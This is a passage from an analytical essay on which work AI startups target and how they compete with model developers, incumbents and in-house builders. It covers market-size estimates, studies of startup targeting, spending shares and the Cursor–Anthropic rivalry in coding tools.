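where $N$ is the number of workers, $w$ is their average annual pay, $s$ is the exposed share of their time and $c$ is the fraction of the saving that suppliers can charge.

The United States had 2,666,000 customer service representative jobs in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Customer Service Representatives*. The Bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) puts their average pay at $46,590. Wagedex's *Paralegals and Legal Assistants Salary*, which republishes the Bureau's data for May 2025, lists 392,880 paralegal jobs with average pay of $69,700. That job count is plausible, since FRED's *Employed full time* (2026) puts the number of full-time paralegals at 378,000.

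No official source gives $s$ or $c$, so the values below are assumptions.

| | Paralegals | Customer service representatives |
|---|---|---|
| Total annual pay | $27.4 billion | $124.2 billion |
| Cautious: 25% of time, 10% charged | $0.7 billion | $3.1 billion |
| Middle: 40% of time, 20% charged | $2.2 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Generous: 80% of time, 30% charged | $6.6 billion | $29.8 billion |

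The total for paralegals is higher than the $23 billion in the first section because it uses newer data and average rather than median pay.

The generous estimate is almost ten times the cautious one for the same occupation, so a founder's estimate of market size depends heavily on which assumptions they choose. Exposure scores don't determine $s$, because they depend on who does the rating and aren't shares of working hours. The formula also assumes AI takes over all the exposed time. If AI only halves that time, the market is half as large.

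Under the middle assumptions, customer service is about 4.5 times as large a market as paralegal work, but only because it has more workers. Suppliers could charge about $5,600 a year for each paralegal and $3,700 for each representative. The market for legal tools is larger than the market for paralegal work alone, because lawyers can use many of the same products and their time costs more. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts median pay at $159,670 for lawyers and $62,890 for paralegals.

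Customer service, by contrast, is many markets. Retailers employ 15% of representatives and insurers 12%, and a tool that handles returns for a shop can't explain an insurance policy. A startup that sold only to retailers would compete for about $1.5 billion of the $9.9 billion, or somewhat less because retailers pay below-average wages.

A field can also be too small. The United States has 13,910 funeral home managers, who together earn about $1.3 billion a year. On the middle assumptions, all the companies selling them AI tools could charge a total of about $100 million a year, however good the tools were.

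The formula leaves out two things that would make these markets larger. The Bureau's wage data exclude benefits and overtime, so an hour of work costs an employer more than the wage alone. Some AI products also do work that nobody was paying for, such as when Doctronic renews a prescription that a patient would otherwise have let lapse. But an employer saves nothing if the freed hours go unused, and would then have little reason to pay for the product.

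### Mistakes, private data and daily routines

Gil writes that code has many properties that suit generative AI, but doesn't list them. One of the most important is probably that software can check much of the code. Customer service meets a looser standard, because a wrong answer about a delivery date usually leads to nothing worse than a second call, and the software can pass difficult cases to a person. Surgery doesn't meet even that standard, because nobody can undo a serious mistake.

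Companies can make some work easier to check by restricting the form of the answer. *The Case for Specialized AI* (Chen and Burch, 2026), published by Contrary's research arm, describes constrained decoding, in which software prevents a model from writing anything that would break a fixed format. For example, a model filling in a billing form could enter only a valid type of code in the code field. But the code could still be wrong for the patient, so this removes only some of the checking.

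Chen and Burch care most about private data and how deeply a product fits into customers' daily work. As an example of failure, they cite 73 companies that launched products for chatting with a PDF in the same week. All of them could buy access to the same models, so none had anything the others couldn't copy. Madrona's *While Big AI Burns Cash, Here's Where Founders Win* gives the opposite example of a startup that spends two years learning how a construction firm handles change orders, which alter the agreed work, and lien waivers, in which a contractor gives up a claim on the property. Model developers have little of this information because firms keep it in their own files.

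A new startup has to win its first customers without private data, and those customers may not let it use their files to improve a product it also sells to their competitors. Private data is therefore more useful as a reason to stay in a field than as a way to enter it.

### Buyers, incumbents, regulators and model developers

A good product can still fail if customers take years to buy it. Gil lists slow buyers as one reason a market may not have taken off. Coding tools sell quickly, and revenue at some companies is rumoured to have risen from nothing to between $50 million and $500 million within two years of launch. Software that supports doctors' decisions is harder to sell because it has to work with hospital systems built up over decades. Madrona points out that these systems don't change just because a better model is available.

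Another way to deal with slow buyers is to acquire them. Gil has funded two companies that buy existing businesses and reorganise them around AI, reasoning that people and processes often hold back adoption more than technology does. Some investors are doing this in accounting. The owner can change how the whole firm works, but needs the money to buy it and the skill to run it.

Incumbent vendors can hold off a startup even with a worse product, because customers already use their software and the vendors can add AI to it. In web search, for example, Gil describes Perplexity as the main startup, and most of its competitors are established companies such as Google. Pharmaceutical compliance looks more open, since Gil describes its suppliers as early and names only one, Blue Note Health. But a short list from an investor is weak evidence that no strong incumbent exists.

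Regulation can keep a startup out of a market or protect it once it is in. Without Utah's agreement, it would have kept Doctronic out. Madrona focuses on the protection. A company that files a client's taxes in 40 jurisdictions and handles the audits builds a record that a newcomer can't buy. Chen and Burch add that security rules push hospitals, banks and defence buyers towards specialised suppliers that can keep data separate and show how they used it.

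Rules can also differ within one occupation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that customer service representatives who give information about insurance or finance may need a state licence. A founder has to find out how such rules apply to software before deciding whether to sell to insurers or shops.

Finally, investors ask whether a model developer is likely to sell the same product. Madrona argues that model developers will avoid work that carries legal liability, depends on private data or requires complicated connections to customers' systems. Filing taxes and taking responsibility for errors involves all three. Coding startups, by contrast, already compete with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which all sell coding tools. Gil thinks model developers may take over more of what coding startups do, because the market is valuable and the developers see code as a route to more general AI.

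Madrona is predicting other companies' plans, and it invests in startups that need the prediction to be right. A model developer that doesn't want to be liable for a tax return could still sell software that prepares the return and leave the client's accountant to sign it.

### Where the criteria conflict

Current models code well, the output is easy to check and customers buy quickly. These strengths attract model developers as well as startups, so coding fails on distance from model developers. The tax service's liability may keep competitors away, but the startup needs enough accuracy, money and trust to accept that liability before it has a record to show customers.

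Investors therefore give conflicting advice about work where mistakes are expensive. A founder who follows the test of error tolerance would avoid it, while Madrona tells founders to look for it, because a legal platform that takes on liability for malpractice is harder to replace than a tool for lawyers. Both can be good advice, but a team with little money and no reputation has more reason to start with work where mistakes are easy to correct.

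Founders may also have to choose between work that today's models can do and work with few competitors. The PDF products worked, which is partly why 73 companies could launch them at once. A founder who picks work that models can't yet do will have fewer competitors but may not have a working product. A startup that chose finance or law because a better model would earn a lot there, as SemiAnalysis did for its GDPx test, would be relying on the next model to do the work.

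Rules that protect a company from competitors also delay its first sale. Doctronic's rivals need permission too, but if other states refused it, that would hurt Doctronic as much as its rivals. None of the investors' lists weights the criteria, so a founder can justify many different fields by emphasising some criteria and ignoring others.

### What startups have built

Researchers can compare investors' stated criteria with the companies they fund. Most use data from Y Combinator, an American investor that funds about 1% of the startups that apply, with $500,000 each, and publishes descriptions of those it funds.

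*Follow the money* (Fenoaltea, Mazzilli and colleagues, 2026) measures which jobs AI startups aim at, based on the 958 companies that Y Combinator had funded by March 2024 and tagged as AI-related. The study used Llama 3, a language model from Meta, to check whether each company's product matched O\*NET's short summary of each of 1,016 occupations. An occupation's score is the number of matching companies, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The score does not measure whether people in those jobs use the products.

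General office clerks score highest on the startup index, and data scientists, managers of computer systems and market research analysts are also near the top. Judges, paediatric surgeons and athletes score very low. Felten's abilities-based measure gives database administrators and lawyers nearly the same exposure because they need similar reasoning abilities. On the startup index, however, database administrators score about 0.8 and lawyers about 0.05.

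Fenoaltea and colleagues suggest two reasons why startups avoid some jobs that AI could theoretically affect. In some, such as surgery, mistakes do too much harm. In others, such as judging court cases, people may object to a machine making the decision even if it decides well. They expect better technology to let startups into the first type of job, while the second depends more on changes in ethics and culture. Among the occupations most exposed on Felten's measure, critical thinking is a crucial skill in about 65% of those that startups target least and 25% of those they target most.

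The low score for lawyers is hard to reconcile with Gil's essay, which treats law as one of the first AI markets to produce clear leaders. The index compares each product with a summary of the whole job, so a tool that only reviews contracts may not match "lawyer". It also counts companies rather than their revenue, so a large legal company adds no more to the score than a tiny one. General office clerks may rank first partly because the summary of their job is broad enough to match many products. Fenoaltea and colleagues acknowledge that the index also leaves out large technology companies.

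The results don't depend much on which startups Y Combinator chooses. Fenoaltea and colleagues repeated the analysis with 830 European startups, and the two sets of scores were highly correlated. But the index covers only companies that investors chose to fund, so it can't show whether investors were right to avoid law, surgery or teaching.

*JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers more recent companies, up to the winter 2026 group, and compares the occupations they target with how well AI agents do the work. The researchers built 130 tasks for 35 occupations in which workers want AI to take over some of their duties, and used a language model to match 2,283 of Y Combinator's AI companies to those occupations. Compared with academic papers on AI agents, the startups focused more on the work of customer service representatives and financial managers.

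Startups were more common in occupations where models scored worse (correlation −0.34), which suggests that founders don't simply choose work AI can already do. They may be choosing work they expect the next model to handle, as Gil recommends. Customers may also see less need for a separate product where an ordinary chatbot is good enough.

The correlation is based on only 35 occupations and is barely distinguishable from zero. Some of the companies were also founded long before these models existed. The model that did the matching placed 2,089 of the 2,283 companies (92%) in at least one of the 35 occupations, which suggests that the matching was rather loose.

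### What workers want from AI

Investors' lists mostly concern the buyer, who is often the employer, rather than the workers who would use the product or lose tasks to it. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations between January and May 2025. Workers rated how much they wanted an AI system to take over each of 844 tasks, after the survey prompted them to think about job loss and how much they enjoyed the work. Separately, 52 AI experts rated how well current systems could do the same tasks.

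Shao and colleagues used the two ratings to sort tasks into four zones:

| | Experts think AI can do it | Experts think AI can't do it yet |
|---|---|---|
| Workers want AI to take it over | "Green Light" | "R&D Opportunity" |
| Workers don't want it to | "Red Light" | "Low Priority" |

Workers favoured automating 46.1% of tasks, most often because it would free time for more valuable work. Their preferences were only weakly correlated with what AI could do (0.17).

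The researchers then matched Y Combinator's companies to the tasks and found that 41.0% of the matches were in the "Red Light" and "Low Priority" zones, where workers don't want automation. They describe this as a mismatch, but they also found no significant difference between the zones in the average number of companies per task. If companies are spread evenly over tasks, about 41% of matches will fall in those zones because about 41% of the tasks do. The startups therefore seem to have ignored workers' wishes rather than sought out work that people want to keep. They also didn't clearly favour tasks that the experts thought AI could do.

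The startups favoured particular occupations. The five with the most matches were all in computing or business data, including programmers, software testers and business intelligence analysts. Database administrators' high score on Fenoaltea and colleagues' index fits this pattern.

Workers' wishes matter to a startup if the workers can refuse to use its product. Among the 28% who expressed worries about AI in interviews, 45% didn't trust its accuracy or reliability and 23% feared losing their jobs. A better product might satisfy the first group but frighten the second. If the buyer wants to replace the workers, as in some customer service departments, the workers' objections may not stop the sale.

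Workers in the arts and media wanted automation for only 17.1% of tasks, and several told interviewers that AI should help with routine work but not create the content. Yet in *Where can AI be used?*, Cai, YeckehZaare and colleagues (2026) classified 13,275 products from an online directory of AI software and found that image and video generation were among the most common uses. Many customers of these products are probably people who would otherwise have hired an artist or gone without a picture, and artists' preferences don't affect their decision to buy.

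The expert ratings date from early 2025, so some tasks in the "R&D Opportunity" zone have probably become feasible. The experts also agreed only moderately. Workers' preferences may change more slowly, but some workers will want different things from AI once they have used a good version.

### Fields with few tools or tests

Cai and colleagues reorganised O\*NET's tasks into a tree of about 40,000 activities. They found that 92% of the AI products they studied fell within 6.8% of the activities, and that 20 activities accounted for more than 35% of the products. Even in a popular group of 222 activities that involve creating information, only 99 had any products.

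Cai and colleagues suggest that entrepreneurs use the empty places in the tree as a checklist of opportunities. Some are probably empty for good reasons. The directory had no products under authorising, assigning or complying, which are activities where somebody has to take responsibility. Others may be empty only because each product is classified under its main activity. Software that helps a drug company comply with regulations could appear under analysing or summarising documents, which would explain why Gil can list compliance as a promising market while the tree has no products there.

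A founder may also find that nobody has built a good test for the chosen field. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya et al., 2026) maps 43 tests of AI agents to American occupations. Computer and mathematical work dominates the tests, although it accounts for only 7.6% of employment. People do 88% of management tasks and 70% of legal tasks on a computer, but management accounts for only 1.4% of the test examples and legal work for 0.3%.

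Wang and colleagues attribute the imbalance to convenience, because test designers prefer tasks that are easy to describe and check. Developers use these tests to improve their models, so a startup in software gets better models without paying for the improvements, but it has to expect competition from the developers. A startup in management or law may need to write its own tests, although APEX-Agents and GDPx have since begun to cover law. Writing private tests costs money, but they could help the startup tell sooner than its rivals whether a new model is worth adopting.

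### Who starts the companies

Founders' careers also affect the choice. *Prompted to Start* (Bena, Bian and Giannetti, 2026) found that after ChatGPT's release, startup formation rose by 20% in industries more exposed to generative AI, relative to less exposed ones. It measured exposure from records of Claude use in December 2024. Founders in the more exposed industries were more likely than before to have worked in exposed occupations. Such founders would know which tasks take the most time and who approves purchases, which outsiders have to learn from customers.

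Bena and colleagues found no sign that these founders had been pushed out of their jobs. Their former employers were hiring, and the founders did not seem to take a pay cut. However, the researchers could match founders to career records for only about a third of the startups. Some of the startups also don't sell AI but use it to run an otherwise ordinary business with fewer people.

More of the new companies are also starting in places with little venture capital, and their founders emphasise technical skills over experience of raising money. If AI lets a small team build a product without much outside funding, the team doesn't need to meet Gil's or Madrona's criteria and could make a good living from a market those investors would consider too small, such as software for funeral homes.

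## How the domain determines who competes

When founders choose what work their product will do, they largely determine which competitors they will face. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *Where Are the Killer AI-Native Application Companies?*, list four threats to application companies: model developers moving into applications, incumbent vendors that hold customers' records, AI agent platforms that control how work moves between programs, and customers who build their own tools. Other startups are a fifth, and few companies face all five equally.

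### How spending divides among sellers

Thousands of companies sell AI, but three of them receive most of what businesses spend on it. TechRadar's *Bad news*, an opinion article from August 2026, puts the number of AI companies above 70,000 and predicts that most won't exist in five years. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), the venture capital firm's latest yearly report on business use of AI, estimates that businesses spend $177 billion a year on it. According to 岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元*, a Chinese newspaper's account of the Menlo report, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google receive 69% of that, up from 50% a year earlier.

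| Menlo's estimates, September 2026 | Annual rate |
|---|---|
| All business spending on using AI | $176.8 billion |
| Received by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | $122.7 billion |
| Spent on applications from any seller | $77.3 billion |
| – coding tools | $34 billion |
| – chatbots and general assistants | $25 billion |
| – all other applications | $18.3 billion |

The rows overlap because developers sell applications too. Companies other than the three developers received $54.1 billion, so if Menlo counts each dollar once, the developers must have sold at least $23.2 billion of the applications. Coding tools could account for all of that. Rojas (2026), in *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year*, reports that two companies split 70% of coding spending, or about $23.8 billion. The last row combines tools for law, medicine, accounting, customer service and everything else.

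Menlo Ventures is an investor in Anthropic, so it benefits if Anthropic looks successful. According to Menlo's report, Anthropic gets 55% of what businesses spend on direct access to models through an API, the connection that other software uses, up from 40% a year earlier. OpenAI gets 31%, up from 27%, and Google gets 9%, down from 21%.

Morning Consult surveyed only about 400 American decision-makers for the report, and Menlo Ventures estimated the totals itself. Menlo has also revised its past figures. The 2025 edition of its *State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* put that year's spending at $37 billion, but the new edition puts it at $33 billion. IDC's figure for 2025 was $307 billion, and Gartner's was $1.478 trillion. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* attributes these differences to what each firm counts as the AI market.

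Anthropic's accounts make the scale of Menlo's estimate plausible. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion, an annual rate of $68 billion. That is 55% of Menlo's estimate of what the three developers receive from businesses, although some of Anthropic's revenue comes from consumers.

### Cheap entry

Anyone can buy access to the best models, so a good model doesn't set a startup apart. Testing an idea also costs little. Menlo's average price for a closed model, which customers can only rent, is about $0.70 per million tokens (words or parts of words), according to 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026). An open-weight model, which anyone can download, averages $0.13. If reviewing a short document takes 50,000 tokens, 10,000 reviews cost $350 with a closed model and $65 with an open one. Agents that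 work for hours use far more tokens.

Fields get crowded when the work requires only public information and no licence, and customers can sign up with a payment card and judge the result immediately. The 73 PDF products that launched in the same week met all these conditions.

In a crowded field, prices fall towards what the model costs. 祝 (2026), in *有用户，有收入，AI 应用却不是好生意*, describes Kuse, which sells an AI workspace and was gaining more than 10,000 users a day in early 2026. Its founder tried to slow this growth because each new user got several dollars' worth of free use, and paying users brought in little more than they cost. After repeated price changes, Kuse's gross margin, the share of sales left after the cost of delivering the product, was barely above zero. The investment firm Bessemer studied 20 fast-growing AI companies, many of which neared $100 million in annual revenue in their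 first year of sales. Their average gross margin was about 25%, compared with about 70% for mature cloud software.

### A supplier that is also a rival

Most application companies rent their model from a developer that could sell to the same customers. Suppose a startup pays $0.40 per task for a model that costs its developer $0.15 to run. The developer earns $0.25 on each task it sells through the startup, and $p - 0.15$ if it sells directly to the customer at a price $p$. Selling directly therefore earns the developer more whenever $p$ is above $0.40. The startup has to charge more than $0.40 to make a profit, because it must also pay its staff, so the developer would earn more by selling directly at any price that is profitable for the startup.

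The startup therefore survives only on what it adds. Say its own costs are $0.10 per task, and customers would pay an extra amount $v$ for its product over the developer's plain version. It can charge $p + v$, so its profit per task is

$$p + v - 0.40 - 0.10$$

| Developer's price | Developer's gain from selling directly | Startup's profit if $v$ is $0.05 | Startup's profit if $v$ is $0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
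| $0.60 | $0.20 | $0.15 | $0.30 |
| $0.45 | $0.05 | $0.00 | $0.15 |
| $0.41 | $0.01 | –$0.04 | $0.11 |

The example assumes that direct selling costs the developer nothing extra. In practice the developer would need salespeople, support staff and connections to customers' systems. If these cost $0.08 per task, it would gain from selling directly only at prices above $0.48. The threat is therefore greatest in fields with many similar customers and little installation work, where the product's value comes mostly from the model.

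A developer can also take more of the startup's profit without competing with it, by raising the $0.40. Constantin (2026), in *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic now charge businesses for usage on top of a base subscription. A developer can also stop supplying a startup. Anthropic cut off the coding company Windsurf while building its own coding agent, and OpenAI moved to end its contract with Cursor after SpaceX bought Cursor. European law gives customers a right to switch suppliers, but that does little for a customer whose supplier cuts it off.

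Anthropic sells tools to companies that build on Claude and also builds its own applications, according to the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) it filed for its stock-market listing. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, quotes the filing's description of those tools: "These primitives are the same ones we use to build our own applications." Anthropic's applications include Claude Code and Claude Cowork, an agent for office work that gained users faster than Claude Code had at the same stage. Lorica (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s IPO* that Anthropic's customers are moving beyond APIs to finished products. OpenAI and Anthropic have both set up sales teams for particular industries, such as healthcare.

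Model developers depend on their rivals too. Anthropic owes at least $269 billion for computing to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also resell its models (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). Google's Gemini also competes with Claude. Competition authorities have paid more attention to these ties than to those between developers and startups. In January 2025, US Federal Trade Commission staff warned that partnerships with cloud companies could make it harder for developers to switch providers and could give the cloud companies sensitive information about them. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority warned in 2024 that firms controlling computing power and data might restrict rivals' access to both.

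### Who owns what the technology needs

The economist David Teece argued in *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986) that inventors often earn less than their imitators because, when a product is easy to copy, the profit tends to go to whoever owns the complementary assets, meaning the other things a firm needs to profit from the technology. EMI, a British company, introduced the CT scanner, but hospitals also wanted training, support and repairs. Rivals that had those services, such as General Electric, took over the market, and EMI left it within about eight years. An application company that rents its model is in a weaker position than EMI was, because EMI owned its invention.

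Teece distinguished assets that anyone can rent, such as cloud servers, from specialised ones that suit a particular product, such as a library of annotated court decisions. Specialised assets matter most for competition, and the likely winner depends on who controls them.

| Who controls the scarce asset | Who has the advantage | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An incumbent vendor | The incumbent, or a startup that it agrees to work with | The law libraries of Westlaw and LexisNexis |
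| The customers | Whichever seller they trust with their files | A construction firm's change orders |
| A regulator | Companies that already have permission | Doctronic's agreement with Utah |
| Nobody | No one in particular, so entry is cheap | Products for chatting with a PDF |

Private records, licences, liability and long buying processes make these assets more important. That usually favours incumbent vendors, which already have the contracts. But where customers keep their own records, a startup can compete if it persuades them to connect their systems.

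Incumbents have already lost some spending to AI sellers. The Information's *New Data Show Anthropic, OpenAI and Other Upstarts Are Eating into Software* reports that AI providers took 8% of spending by customers of Zip, which sells purchasing software. SaaStr's *AI Spend Hit $177 Billion This Year* (2026), which summarises Menlo's survey, reports that only 22% of AI spending, or about $39 billion, came out of software budgets.

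### Spending that rises with the market

A larger market usually has room for more firms, but John Sutton explained in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) why it can fail to when buyers strongly favour the best or best-known product. As such a market grows, a lead in quality or fame wins more sales, so each firm spends more to get one. The cost of competing rises with the market, and few firms can afford it however large the market gets. Sutton's main evidence was advertising in food and drink industries in six countries.

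Suppose the sellers in a field share its sales equally and have 25% of their revenue left to cover fixed costs, such as research. The number that can survive is then

$$N = \frac{0.25 \times \text{total sales}}{\text{fixed cost per firm}}$$

| Total annual sales | Firms that survive if each needs $10 million | Firms that survive if each must spend 5% of the field's total sales |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 25 | 5 |
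| $10 billion | 250 | 5 |

General models look like the right-hand column. Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing. It went from a $974 million operating profit in the second quarter to a $567 million loss in the third, partly because of $5 billion in short-term computing. Menlo estimates that companies spend $102.5 billion a year on developing models. Heavy spending has paid off for Anthropic so far. Lorica reports that its revenue per dollar of computing, including the cost of training, rose from about $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026.

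The mechanism is strongest in fields where a slightly better answer is worth a lot, such as software or securities trading. It is weaker where a cheap model is good enough, as with routine insurance enquiries, because customers won't pay for further improvement. It is also weaker where a firm has to repeat its investment for each niche. A company that has learned one state's rules for home-care billing, for example, still has to learn the next state's.

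Even where this mechanism keeps the number of firms small, the leader can change. Google's share of API spending fell by more than half in one year.

### Switching costs and the use of several models

An application company that can move between models depends less on any one supplier. Switching is easy when tasks are short and someone can check the results quickly, because the company can run the same tasks on two models and compare them. It is harder for long agent workflows that engineers have adjusted to how one model behaves. *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026) uses the prospectus to illustrate the risks of relying on a single supplier. The risks Anthropic discloses there include changes to usage limits and the retirement of models that customers have built on.

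Switching can also make the original supplier a stronger competitor. In the example above, suppose another developer offers the startup an equally good model for $0.25 per task. If the startup accepts, its costs fall by $0.15 per task. But the original developer no longer earns anything from the startup, so it now gains by selling directly at any price above $0.15, whereas before it needed a price above $0.40. The startup may do better to use the offer to negotiate a lower price with its existing supplier.

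Open-weight models strengthen that kind of threat even if few companies carry it out. Menlo estimates that their share of the tokens American businesses use rose from 11% to 19% in the year to September 2026, while their share of spending on models fell from 6% to 4%. Patience (2026) argues in *Patience on AI* that these models limit what the leading developers can charge even if they don't win market share. They probably limit prices most for easy, high-volume work, since customers with the hardest tasks have fewer substitutes.

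Switching costs also protect an application company. Once a firm's staff have learned a product and its records and approvals run through it, the firm won't leave for a slightly better competitor. A field therefore suits startups best when models are easy to swap but the product isn't. Professional work with long-running files, such as litigation or audits, comes close to this, but writing a single marketing email doesn't, because nothing carries over from one job to the next.

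### Training one's own model

A startup can also stop renting a model for part of its work and run its own. Usually it takes an open-weight model and trains it further (post-training) on examples of its own work. If running its own model costs $0.10 per task, renting one costs $0.40, and development costs $3 million a year, the startup saves money once it handles more than 10 million tasks a year.

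This favours fields with many similar tasks and reliable records of which answers were right. Customer service has both, and Decagon, which sells AI agents for it, now sends 80% of customer queries through its own models. A consulting firm that does a few hundred very different projects a year has neither. Post-training is still uncommon. Menlo found that 10% of the AI developers it surveyed used it, up from 6% a year earlier, and 91% of those using it relied on outside partners.

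An application company can save a lot by using its own model. The gross margin of Harvey, the legal AI company, fell from about 50% at the start of 2026 to minus 50% by June as customers used its agents more. It became positive again after Harvey released its own model in August, though Harvey also made other changes to how it uses AI. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the matter, pointed out at an investor forum that Harvey still needs Claude Opus for its hardest tasks. But an application company can rent a stronger model for difficult cases and still cut its bill.

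Intercom, a customer service company, released its own model in March 2026, and the share of enquiries the AI resolved for one customer rose from 68% to 75%. Tunguz (2026), in *A New Axis of Competition*, thinks such advantages in quality may be temporary because general models keep improving. A company would then have to keep training new versions to maintain its lead.

### Customers who build their own tools

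Coding agents also make it cheaper for customers to write their own software. Suppose a product costs $20 per employee per month, and two engineers who together cost $500,000 a year could build and maintain a substitute. A bank with 5,000 users would pay $1.2 million a year for the product, so it could save money by building its own. For a firm with 50 users, buying the product would be cheaper, at $12,000 a year.

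Building a tool in-house is most attractive to large customers that have their own engineers and unusual procedures, and whose own staff will be the only users. It is less attractive when the software has to keep up with changing regulations, or when the customer wants somebody else to be liable for mistakes. A startup that sells to small firms, such as dental practices, is therefore less likely to lose customers to in-house tools than one that sells to large banks, although reaching small firms takes more selling.

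Spending on AI is very uneven, which suggests that only a small group of firms is ready to build at scale. Using data from Ramp, a business payments company, Kharazian (2026) reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that the median firm spends $16.32 per employee per month on AI, while the top 1% spend a median of $10,200. That 1% also provides 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic receive from businesses in Ramp's data. In Menlo's 2025 survey, companies bought 76% of their AI tools and built 24%, according to Aigazine. Coding agents have improved a lot since then, so the share that companies build has probably risen.

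### Will model developers absorb the applications?

Some people in the industry expect model developers to take over most AI applications. One person who has dealt with more than a hundred AI startups told 祝 that the application business was stone dead. 祝 argues that models keep absorbing the features startups invent, so finding a need, winning users and earning revenue no longer guarantee that a company will last. Some founders have responded by training their own models or by selling finished work instead of software.

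Beliūnas (2026), in *Build Where AI Labs Can't Follow*, agrees that the developers will take a large share but thinks founders can predict which share. On this view, each new model wipes out general assistants and document-chat tools. Companies that run regulated, multi-step processes and either hold their customers' records or take responsibility for results get stronger, because a better model also improves their product. Beliūnas's examples are Harvey in law, Basis in accounting and Sierra in customer service. All three were already successful when Beliūnas chose them, so they don't show how many startups with the same features failed. Beliūnas also sells a guide to founders, who are more likely to buy it if they believe the outcome is predictable.

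Menlo's figures give some support to both views. Spending on coding applications is now 7.7 times its 2025 level and spending on general assistants about three times, which implies that all other applications were worth roughly $6 billion in 2025. They are now worth $18.3 billion, so specialists as a group nearly tripled their sales, although their share of application spending fell from about a third to a quarter. Most of the new spending went to coding and general assistants, where model developers sell their own products.

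The developers have not yet earned much per worker outside coding. Businesses pay Anthropic an average of less than $75 a month, or under $900 a year, for each Claude Enterprise user who doesn't write code. Under the middle assumptions of the previous section's market estimate, suppliers could charge about $3,700 a year for each customer service representative and $5,600 for each paralegal. Either those assumptions are too generous or a general assistant is worth much less to a profession than a tool that takes over its main tasks.

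Finance will test the claim that regulation keeps developers out. Madrona expects developers to avoid work that carries legal liability, but Almazora (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* that Anthropic is pushing into the software that financial advisers use, even as it lists liability for its agents' actions among its risks. The specialists haven't visibly suffered so far: The Information reported in September that revenue was rising at Rogo and Hebbia, which sell AI tools to financial firms, while they faced the threat of a "Claude Finance" product. In a market this young, both sides can grow by winning new customers, but they will have to take customers from each other if growth slows. AI spending in Ramp's records rose by only 1.65% in October.

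## Software engineering and customer support

Model developers and application companies already take customers from each other in software but mostly not in customer support, although both occupations rank near the top of most exposure lists and employers have cut back on young workers in both. The work in both fields is also comparatively easy to check, since a programmer can run the tests and a support manager can see whether the customer wrote in again.

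### What coding tools do

GitHub, a Microsoft company that hosts much of the world's code, released Copilot, the first widely used AI coding tool, in 2021. It suggested the next few lines while a programmer typed and ran on Codex, a model that OpenAI had trained on public code. OpenAI now uses the name Codex for a coding agent. That agent and Anthropic's Claude Code, which came out in February 2025, take an instruction, read the project's files, write a change, run the tests and fix what fails.

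Anthropic's stock-market filing shows how far AI has moved into software engineering. Rijo reports that NASA engineers used Claude Code to plan a drive by the Perseverance rover on Mars. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) reports that Claude writes 90% of its own code. Anthropic sells the tool, so it has reason to publicise that figure. The figure also doesn't measure Claude's share of the work, because people still have to decide what to build and review what the agent wrote.

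Controlled trials found smaller and less consistent gains, though they tested tools that are now old. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) covers 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Developers randomly given access to Copilot completed about 26% more tasks, with a wide margin of error.

In METR's 2025 trial, experienced developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. The sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI, mostly Cursor with Claude models. Afterwards they still believed AI had made them about 20% faster, which is a reason to distrust surveys that ask programmers how much time they save. METR's follow-up in early 2026 pointed to a speed-up, but the estimate was unreliable because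 many developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

### How Cursor's supplier became its rival

Four MIT graduates founded the company behind Cursor in 2022 and launched the product in March 2023 as an improved version of Microsoft's free code editor, with AI built in. Anthropic depended on Cursor almost as much as Cursor depended on Claude. *“AI编程新贵”Cursor来时路*, a history of the company by 鲍 on the Chinese site 华尔街见闻, quotes an employee who estimated that Cursor's purchases once supplied 40% to 50% of Anthropic's revenue.

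Anthropic's revenue was still concentrated in 2025. 量子位 (2026), in *Anthropic招股书，全招了*, reports that two unnamed customers each supplied 12% of it, or about $550 million. Some investors had guessed that the two largest customers were Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Both products also offer other developers' models, so either could have moved its spending to those developers.

According to 鲍, Anthropic's executives privately assured Cursor before releasing Claude Code that the product was more a research project than a major commercial effort. In February 2026, Claude Code was earning $2.5 billion a year, about $500 million more than Cursor, and developers were announcing online that they had cancelled Cursor for it. The story relies heavily on unnamed Cursor employees, so it is mostly Cursor's version of the dispute.

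Cursor also had a negative gross margin. On 5 January 2026 its chief executive, Michael Truell, told staff at an urgent meeting that the company had to build its own models. Cursor started from Kimi, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and trained it further on coding. The company says it did more than 85% of the work on Composer 2.5, the version it released in May. A Cursor engineer attributed the model's popularity to its speed and low price.

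Training and running such models takes a lot of computing power. In April SpaceX, which owns the Grok models, gained the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion. Had it declined, it would have owed Cursor $10 billion and computing resources. The purchase closed in August (Moon, 2026, *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*). Cursor said SpaceX's chips would let it build stronger models that cost less to run (Sunil, 2026, *SpaceX completes $60 billion acquisition of Cursor AI*). SpaceX benefited too, since Elon Musk has said that large amounts of Cursor data helped improve Grok.

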